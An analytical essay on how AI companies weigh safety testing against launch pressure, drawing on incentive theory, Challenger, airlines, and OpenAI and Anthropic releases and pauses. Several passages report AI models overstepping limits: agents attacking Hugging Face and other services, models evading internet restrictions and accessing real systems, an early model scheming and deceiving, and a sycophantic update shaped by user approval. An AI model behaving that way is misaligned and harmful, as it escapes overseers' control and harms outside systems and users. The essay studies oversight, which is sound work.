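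The effect of ambiguity also depends on where it is. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) is a case study of a cooperative whose vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. Its bylaws were also vague, but that let members reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent. One cooperative is weak evidence about AI companies, but the distinction seems useful. People can work together for years without agreeing on what "responsible" means, but they need to know who decides whether to launch. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, Anthropic's policy does not specify who decides.

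### Why safety work can lose even when it is rewarded

Executives also respond to rewards such as money, promotion and praise. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) developed the standard economic model of a worker with several tasks. Its leading example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which are much harder to measure.

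In a simple version for an AI executive, $t_1$ is effort on capability and $t_2$ is effort on safety. The rewards for a unit of each are $a_1$ and $a_2$. Effort is costly to the executive, and the cost is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + g\,t_1 t_2$$

The number $g$, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the two kinds of work compete. If $g$ is positive, more work on one makes work on the other more costly, as it would for someone with a limited number of hours in the day. The executive keeps adding effort of each kind until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

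$$a_1 = t_1 + g\,t_2 \qquad a_2 = t_2 + g\,t_1$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$t_1 = \frac{a_1 - g\,a_2}{1 - g^2} \qquad t_2 = \frac{a_2 - g\,a_1}{1 - g^2}$$

If the formula for safety effort gives a negative number, the executive does no safety work and sets $t_1 = a_1$. The table shows the results for $g = 0.5$.

| Reward for capability | Reward for safety | Capability effort | Safety effort |
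|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With a capability reward of 1, the executive does no safety work until the safety reward passes 0.5. For someone already putting in one unit of capability effort, even the first bit of safety work is a burden of 0.5 per unit. A company could therefore sincerely reward safety at 0.4 and still get no safety work.

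The last two rows show that safety effort also depends on the reward for capability. With the safety reward held at 0.8, raising the capability reward from 1 to 1.2 cuts safety effort by a third, and lowering it from 1 to 0.8 raises safety effort by a third. A new bonus for shipping on time can therefore reduce safety work even if the safety budget doesn't change.

If the two kinds of work help each other, $g$ is negative and the problem can disappear. At $g = -0.5$, with a capability reward of 1 and no safety reward, the executive still puts 0.67 units of effort into safety. Training a model to follow instructions probably helps both capability and safety, but delaying a launch does not.

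#### Why the safety reward tends to be smaller

Measurement is the main reason. A bonus tied to a noisy measure is partly a lottery, and people who dislike risk have to be paid extra to accept one. In the simplest case, where the two tasks don't affect each other's cost, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is

$$a = \frac{B}{1 + r\,\sigma^2}$$

Here $B$ is what a unit of the work is worth to the company, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the measure, and the cost of effort has the same quadratic form as before. Suppose $B$ and $r$ are both 1. If the variance is 0.25 for capability and 4 for safety, the best rewards are 0.8 for capability and 0.2 for safety, even though the two kinds of work are equally valuable.

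Safety is hard to measure because success mostly means that nothing happened, whereas everyone knows whether a model shipped on time. Suppose each of an executive's launches carries a 0.4% chance of severe harm. The chance of ten launches without severe harm is about 96%. For a more careful executive, who keeps the risk at 0.1% per launch, it is 99%. After ten launches the two will usually have the same clean record, and the less careful one may well have shipped sooner.

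#### What a company could do about it

Paying executives more for a poor measure of safety may lead them to chase the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be better instead to reduce the reward for work that is easy to measure. Suppose safety can't be measured at all, but the executive values it as if the company paid 0.4 per unit. If each kind of work is worth 1 to the company, $g$ is 0.5 and capability can be measured perfectly, the best capability reward under their formula is 0.5. The executive then puts 0.4 into capability and 0.2 into safety. At a reward of 1, the executive would work only on capability.

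When a job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why people renovating their homes rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A builder racing for the bonus could neglect details that the owner can't specify in advance.

A company can also restrict the competing activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward. A launch gate could work the same way, by stopping a release when bonuses can't reliably produce the care it needs. In their model, it is also better to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. They warn that this isn't always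 possible, because some workers can always speed up a single task by taking less care.

Bengt Holmstrom was still cautious about bonuses 25 years later. Gibbons quotes him as concluding that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very dysfunctional" and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all.

#### What the model leaves out

The most important thing Holmstrom and Milgrom's model leaves out is disagreement over priorities. They assume that the company already knows what each kind of work is worth and only has to get the worker to do it. When the two mandates have no agreed order, nobody has settled what safety work is worth ($B$ in the model). The model also includes harm to strangers only if the company cares about it or expects to pay for it. And it fits a head of research better than a chief executive, who has a lot of influence over everyone else's rewards.

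The effect should run in the same direction at AI companies, where launch dates and test scores are much easier to observe than accidents that didn't happen. Its size depends on $g$ and on informal rewards that outsiders can't see. Companies can make some safety work more measurable, as Anthropic did when it set itself a deadline for an internal method of finding jailbreaks. But a strong reward for meeting that deadline could draw effort away from safety work that has no deadline.

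### How airlines respond to crashes

Airlines are a good place to look at real choices between safety and profit because their crashes and the make-up of their fleets are public. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve, professors at the business school INSEAD, studied these choices in *Safe or Profitable? The Pursuit of Conflicting Goals* (2019). They combined passenger aircraft data from airfleets.net with accident records for airlines worldwide, counting only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. They looked at whether airlines sold aircraft after such accidents, when they might want to replace models that seemed less safe. Replacing aircraft is expensive because an airline usually has to sell at a discount and buy at a premium.

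Gaba and Greve report in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* that less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell aircraft after an accident, even though richer airlines could more easily afford to. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased aircraft sales by 55% after an accident, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Bad press about a model had a similar but weaker effect.

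One explanation is that managers whose company is doing badly worry about its survival, and favour whichever goal seems to matter more to it. An airline that is doing badly might not survive another crash, while a strong one probably would. This would explain why managers favoured safety most clearly when their airline was falling short on both goals.

A struggling airline might also sell aircraft to raise cash, but a constant need for cash wouldn't explain why sales rose after an accident. A bigger limitation is that selling aircraft isn't the same as being safe. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* notes, despite its title, that an airline's safety record tends to get worse when profits are low. Greve suggests that senior managers, who decide on the fleet, understand what an accident would do to the company, while people further down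 may cut costs without seeing the danger. Senior managers may even replace aircraft partly to compensate for that cost-cutting.

The evidence from accidents is more complicated. Peter Madsen studied American airlines between 1990 and 2007, a period with 915 recorded accidents. According to BYU, he found that the risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target, which fits the idea that people cut corners when a small saving would let them meet the target. A study of 372 airlines in 70 countries, described by Corvinus University of Budapest, linked better corporate governance to better safety, partly because well-run airlines had the money for newer aircraft and more training. These are correlations, so they can't show how much safety would change if an airline simply became richer.

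Gaba and Greve's result could easily reverse in an AI company. Gaba and Joseph describe a study of companies that received public ratings for their governance. Those with both poor profits and poor ratings were the least likely to adopt the practices that the ratings rewarded, presumably because a bad governance rating rarely puts a company out of business. Financial pressure should make AI executives more careful if they see an accident as the greatest threat to their company's survival, but less careful if they see falling behind a competitor as the greater threat. Anthropic's account of new models driving its revenue suggests that the fear of falling behind is serious.

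Crashes are also easier to see, and to trace to the company responsible, than many of the harms an AI model might cause. The airline evidence therefore applies best to public incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. It gives much less reason to expect a strong reaction to an early warning that only a few employees have seen.

### The night before Challenger

A deadline can also change who has to prove what. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for the Florida launch site was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints, and the company recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

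NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence. The coldest flight had shown the worst leak of hot gas past a seal, but a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, objected to a new launch condition the night before a launch and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

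Lund later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, that he was used to having to show NASA that his company was ready to fly. That night he found himself trying to prove that the booster would fail, and he couldn't. Thiokol's data hadn't changed during the call. They were too weak to stop the launch if the engineers had to prove it was dangerous, but worrying enough to stop it if NASA had to show it was safe.

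The data also looked weaker than they were, because the discussion focused on flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had shown signs of heat damage to the O-rings, while every colder launch had. This was a good reason to wait for a warmer day, though it didn't prove that the seals would fail.

#### Did anyone break the rules?

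The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers mostly followed the rules, and rejected the popular story that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Engineers first found unexpected damage to the seals in 1981. They analysed it, formally judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each such judgement made the next easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986 Thiokol had approved the joint many times, so its sudden recommendation not to fly contradicted its own record, and NASA's managers asked for hard data, as was always the practice in their engineering culture. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 drew on her work.

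Her critics think she places too little blame on the managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that she had substituted culture for power as the explanation, since the engineers had recognised the danger and their superiors had overruled them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. In his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), he put much of the blame on pressure from NASA.

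Vaughan explains very well how seal damage came to look normal, and why the engineers' case seemed weak by the time they made it. Her account is less convincing than Perrow's about the half-hour private discussion at Thiokol, where four managers made the final decision and the engineers who objected had no vote.

#### How much applies to AI companies

Challenger is a single case, and it is famous because it ended in disaster. NASA had launched other shuttles under pressure and they came back safely, so we can't tell from this case how often reversing the burden of proof leads to harm. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because waiting for warmer weather might have taken a few days, while fixing a fault in an AI model could take months.

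The burden of proof may matter even more for AI. Thiokol's engineers had a specific part, a specific temperature and photographs of earlier damage, and they still couldn't prove their case overnight. A safety team worried about how a new model might behave will often have less evidence. If it has to prove danger before a launch date, it will usually fail, even if the model is dangerous.

Vaughan's slower mechanism has a close parallel in how companies judge marginal risk. A company that compares each model only with the last one it released can accept a small increase in risk every time, just as NASA and Thiokol accepted a little more damage to the seals, without any single decision looking reckless. When OpenAI treats a model that may have crossed a capability threshold as if it has, it puts the burden of proof on those who argue for less caution. Lund's first recommendation did the same,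 but he reversed it within hours.

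## How are release dates and safety testing settled in practice?

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o before the model's safety tests were done, and some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through the tests to meet it, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post for *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (July 2024). The tests, an early trial of the company's Preparedness Framework, took one week. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and it launched the model on 13 May.

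OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said a week had been long enough to finish the tests, but that the timing was squeezed and the team was rethinking its approach. The company and its critics therefore agree on roughly what happened but disagree about whether a week was enough.

That September, The Wall Street Journal reported in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* that executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's developer conference, which opened on 14 May. Its sources said that testing took nine days and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August, rated persuasion as borderline "medium" risk, a level at which the framework permitted release. Outsiders can't tell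 whether the sources described a real breach or an early result that later work corrected.

The most serious claim about who decided comes from *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. They allege that Altman personally brought the launch forward to beat Google and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The newspaper reports support only the part about Google.

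Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned the same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint four days after the launch. He described a trend over several years, so his complaint is weak evidence about this particular decision.

Other parts of the same launch were slower. The outside red-teamers described earlier worked from early March until late June, according to the system card, because OpenAI had held back the model's new voice features. In June it postponed those features by a month, saying it was improving the model's ability to refuse certain content and needed to prepare its infrastructure for millions of users. The company was apparently willing to delay a feature that also wasn't ready for reasons other than safety.

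A fixed release date shortens testing more than other work because so much of testing comes last. Suppose a company plans eight weeks of training and four weeks of testing, with a launch at the end of week 12. If training overruns by three weeks and the company keeps the launch date, only one week is left for testing. A 38% overrun in training has then cut testing by 75%, without anyone deciding that safety mattered less.

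### Does less time mean less testing?

By April 2025, short safety tests seemed to be normal at OpenAI. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the testing, who said that staff and outside groups had days to assess new models. Some testers had less than a week to check o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 16 April, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

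OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defence is reasonable up to a point. If software can test a model on 10,000 questions about pathogens overnight, a test that once took a month may be just as thorough when done in a day.

Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. People need time to get to know a model, try something odd, and follow it up. METR, which tested o3 before its release, reported that it had done so "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort might have drawn out better performance from the model. This first-hand account from a named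 organisation is more useful than most of the anonymous complaints, though METR was only one of several testers.

Some of Criddle's sources also worried that OpenAI tested earlier versions of a model and then released a later one. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. If so, testing an earlier version saves time and misses little. But the outside testers have to take the company's word for it, and the sycophancy update released two weeks later showed how much a few adjustments could change a model.

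### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the best account of a release decision that any of these companies has published. It concerns a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the company's first explanation thin, compared this one to a good engineering report on a system failure.

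The problem began in training, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through four kinds of review. Automated tests of its usefulness and behaviour looked good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had tests for problems like deception, but had mainly used them to track progress. In an A/B test, which compared two versions of the model among a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new one. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks", warned that it felt slightly off.

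OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company therefore had to choose between favourable metrics and a few people's unease, and it relied on the metrics. It later called this "the wrong call". The admission is more believable because it is against the company's interest, but OpenAI did not say who made the decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter explanation.

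Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI was warned about the model's sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, November 2025) cites employees who described a stronger warning. They said the team responsible for the model's behaviour had noticed that it validated users excessively, and had set up a chat channel to discuss this before the launch. If the employees are right, the company had a specific warning. Even in OpenAI's version, the only people who noticed a problem were overruled.

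#### How much is a vague warning worth?

An executive who overrules uneasy testers will usually be right, even when more testing is justified. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they object to 30 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 24% (30 out of 125). That risk is probably worth a few more days of testing. But about three in four of the updates that testers object to have no serious fault, so an executive who ignores every objection may well conclude that the testers worry too much.

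The favourable user trial should have changed that figure only if faulty updates do worse in such trials than sound ones do. Flattery may do better. If 90% of sycophantic updates please users in a trial, against 70% of sound ones, a good result pushes the chance of a fault up from 24% to 29%. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that testers and users react independently.)

The trial was also a poor check on this update, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were among the things it measured in its trials. A model that had learnt to win approval at the expense of good advice would probably pass.

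#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said indirect measurements or testers' judgement could be enough to block one, even when user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before general release.

The main change shifts some of the burden of proof to those who want to launch. A vague worry from testers can now be enough to stop a launch despite a good user trial, which was unlikely under the old process. Someone still has to decide when a worry is enough, and OpenAI set no level of concern at which a launch must stop.

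The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that a newer and safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a target of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could count its daily users, but not the people whom a more careful model had spared from bad advice.

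### Sworn evidence on skipped reviews

Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, produced testimony about whether a model had to go through a safety review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026).

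Murati's evidence about what Altman told her is fairly strong. She gave it under oath, and *The Optimist*, by the journalist Keach Hagey, had described the same episode a year earlier, including the denial by the company's top lawyer that he had given any such clearance. Murati now runs a competing company, but she is not simply hostile to Altman. She also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026).

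Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, without a review. Her testimony does not prove this. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who was charging $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, to assume it was true. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. He was giving an opinion on the assumed facts and had no evidence of his own about the release.

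Two former directors described a board that knew too little to step in. Tasha McCauley said the board had come to doubt what Altman told it. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released in 2022 without any communication with the board. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her account needs more caution than Murati's. Under cross-examination, Altman denied that he had fostered a culture of lying and said he was honest and trustworthy (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

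The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. So neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether any release had bypassed a review.

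Two weeks later, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) made the broader allegation that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. It alleges this "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff thinks it is true but doesn't know first-hand. If it is true, a dual-mandate executive makes the final choice about features.

Murati's story matters whether or not Altman was honest, because a launch review can stop only the releases that somebody submits to it. GPT-4 Turbo was a version of a model OpenAI had already released. The company expected the sycophantic update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it. Whoever decides that a release is minor can spare it most of the scrutiny without arguing that it is safe. OpenAI seems to have learnt this from the sycophancy episode, since one of the lessons it drew was that no launch is small.

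### Models that arrived before their safety reports

The same kind of classification affects what companies publish. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. In March, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, widely available without a safety report. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) quoted Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, as saying that the release was experimental and the report would come with the full release. Google published a first version of the report about three weeks after the launch.

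The gap was longer at xAI, which launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card, a short safety report, in late August. According to Fortune (2025), Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. He pointed out that the model was searching for Musk's opinions before answering questions on political subjects. Marks works for a competitor, but anybody could check his claim about the model's behaviour.

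A company that publishes its safety report late may still have run the tests. Doshi said Google had already tested the model and tried to make it misbehave, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But nobody outside the companies could examine this evidence before the release was decided. Publishing the report on launch day gives critics only a little more time, though it does commit the company to finishing the report by then.

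These cases show the pattern at companies other than OpenAI, though they concern paperwork more than testing. Most leaked accounts of testing come from OpenAI, which could mean that OpenAI is worse or that more of its employees talk to journalists. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who criticised OpenAI at the trial, also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse, according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms, a weak source.

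### Releases that waited

Several companies have held a model back. The clearest case at OpenAI is its open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2025, a week before the planned release, Altman announced a delay for more safety tests and said he didn't know how long they would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. Much of the extra caution was probably because OpenAI can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas it restored the old version of GPT-4o in a day.

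Anthropic says in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it held back the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead. ChatGPT came out that November and became the market leader, and Claude launched the following March. In hindsight, the decision to wait looks very expensive. The account of that decision is Anthropic's own, but the order of the launches is a matter of record.

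In 2025 an outside tester's objection led Anthropic to change a model before launch. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and said it had largely fixed the problem before the release in May. Apollo had recorded specific examples of bad behaviour, which was far more evidence than OpenAI's uneasy testers had. The objection may not have delayed the release, because Anthropic was still training the model.

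In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He was responding to calls for the whole industry to slow down, and implied that this wasn't necessary. Because the delay supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves, independent evidence of how long it lasted and who asked for it would be useful.

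Delays for safety testing are almost certainly more common than the public record suggests. A safety team that asks for two more weeks and gets them has no reason to tell the press, and if the company never announced a release date, outsiders won't notice the delay. The two formal requests for delay that Kolter described, for example, became public because he testified under oath in a lawsuit. Companies also like to publicise their own restraint, so the known delays may be the ones that flatter them most. Neither testimony nor company announcements reliably show how often safety takes priority.

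A delay also depends on someone being willing to ask for it. Campbell testified that at the end of 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which studied the company's readiness for AGI. She left because she saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. They said the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The two sides dispute the reason, but the dismissals may discourage employees from challenging a launch date whichever side is right.

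### From one launch to the next

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in the Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

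Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching how people use it, and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

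In its report on sycophancy, OpenAI argued for iterative deployment on the grounds that no set of tests can anticipate every problem and that real use shows which problems matter. It made an exception for severe risks it already knows about, such as help with biological weapons, and said it tests for these extensively before launch. It also said it hadn't fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Longer laboratory testing might never have revealed that.

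The argument for waiting to see what goes wrong works best when a failure is visible, limited and easy to undo. The update's sycophancy was visible within days, and OpenAI could undo the update, though not what the model had already told people. Robinson is mainly concerned with failures that don't meet those conditions, above all an irreversible loss of control over an AI system, which the company couldn't repair after seeing what went wrong.

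Some of his evidence supports this argument better than it supports his complaint about launches. The attack on Hugging Face and a later case in which a model got around restrictions on its internet access both happened during internal tests. Neither involved a product release, so slower releases might not have prevented them. They suggest that OpenAI was also learning by trial and error inside the laboratory, where a mistake could still harm outsiders.

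The comparison with nuclear power and aviation also has limits. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that those industries learnt many of their lessons from disasters that killed thousands of people. Their engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than anyone understands a frontier model. Robinson accepts part of this, writing that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release and that companies need new science as well as more care. If so, running the same tests for more weeks would only partly help.

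An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to The Indian Express. The spokesperson also mentioned tighter security, better live monitoring and more work with outside testers. OpenAI had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests, which is some evidence for its claim. But the complaint was about the company's usual pace, which one cancelled launch doesn't address, and Mark Chen had written to staff about faster release cycles only that July.

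Robinson said he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the speed of the work made this next to impossible. Each launch has its own tests and safety report to finish by a deadline. No deadline forces anyone to argue that the whole schedule is too fast, so people can always put it off until after the next launch.

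## What made AI companies stop or delay work in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work more than a dozen times in 2026, usually after one of their models did something it wasn't supposed to do. A threshold written in advance clearly prompted the stop or delay in only one case.

Most of OpenAI's stoppages followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune (2026), the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own models, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which they had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

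The table compares the main cases. GPT-6 Astra is the model OpenAI released in September. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, before reinforcement learning.

| Work that stopped | Trigger | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a model built for long tasks | The model got round restrictions | Training and safety work on the model | Unpublished, but over some weeks before 20 July | New tests and monitoring, then limited access |
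| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | Other training | Two weeks | Tighter isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: part of the work on Astra | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Astra work that met the strictest security standard | From 7 August, ending at different times for different work | A move to more secure environments |
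| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Work on less capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Attempts to break out, then repairs |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Indefinite | Unknown |
| Anthropic: most new product features | Security team's view that defences were falling behind | Some feature work | April to early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team |
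| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Claude's access to real systems | Internal tests, after a brief pause | Over by 31 August | New practices for testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Claude's access to real systems | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Automatic blocking or manual review |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A new internal standard | Launches of finished models | At least six weeks, to January | Better security and alignment |

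The companies have said little about who made these decisions. In its accounts of the summer's stoppages, OpenAI wrote only that "we" paused the work, so outsiders can't tell whether the order came from Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Altman defended the August pause in public and Amodei announced the pretraining delay, so each presumably approved the decision at his company. Anthropic did say that its security team directed its effort in April.

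### The one written threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

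OpenAI then required its strictest security for any work involving Astra. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new standard, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

This is the year's best example of a priority rule changing what a company did. OpenAI had set the level before it knew what Astra could do, and it acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof.

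The threshold forced OpenAI to improve its safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged when they were good enough to launch Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level and that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI began the release two days later, 27 days after its first announcement.

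OpenAI gave some evidence for that judgement. Researchers took the hardest tasks from the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack and checked whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI ran both sets of tests itself, and a model that passes a test based on the last incident could still fail in a new way.

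### Stopping after an incident

OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, but it paused internal use before it knew about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of several similar incidents before the pause. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the model got around the restrictions on outside access and also posted them on a public website.

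Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures with new monitoring in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

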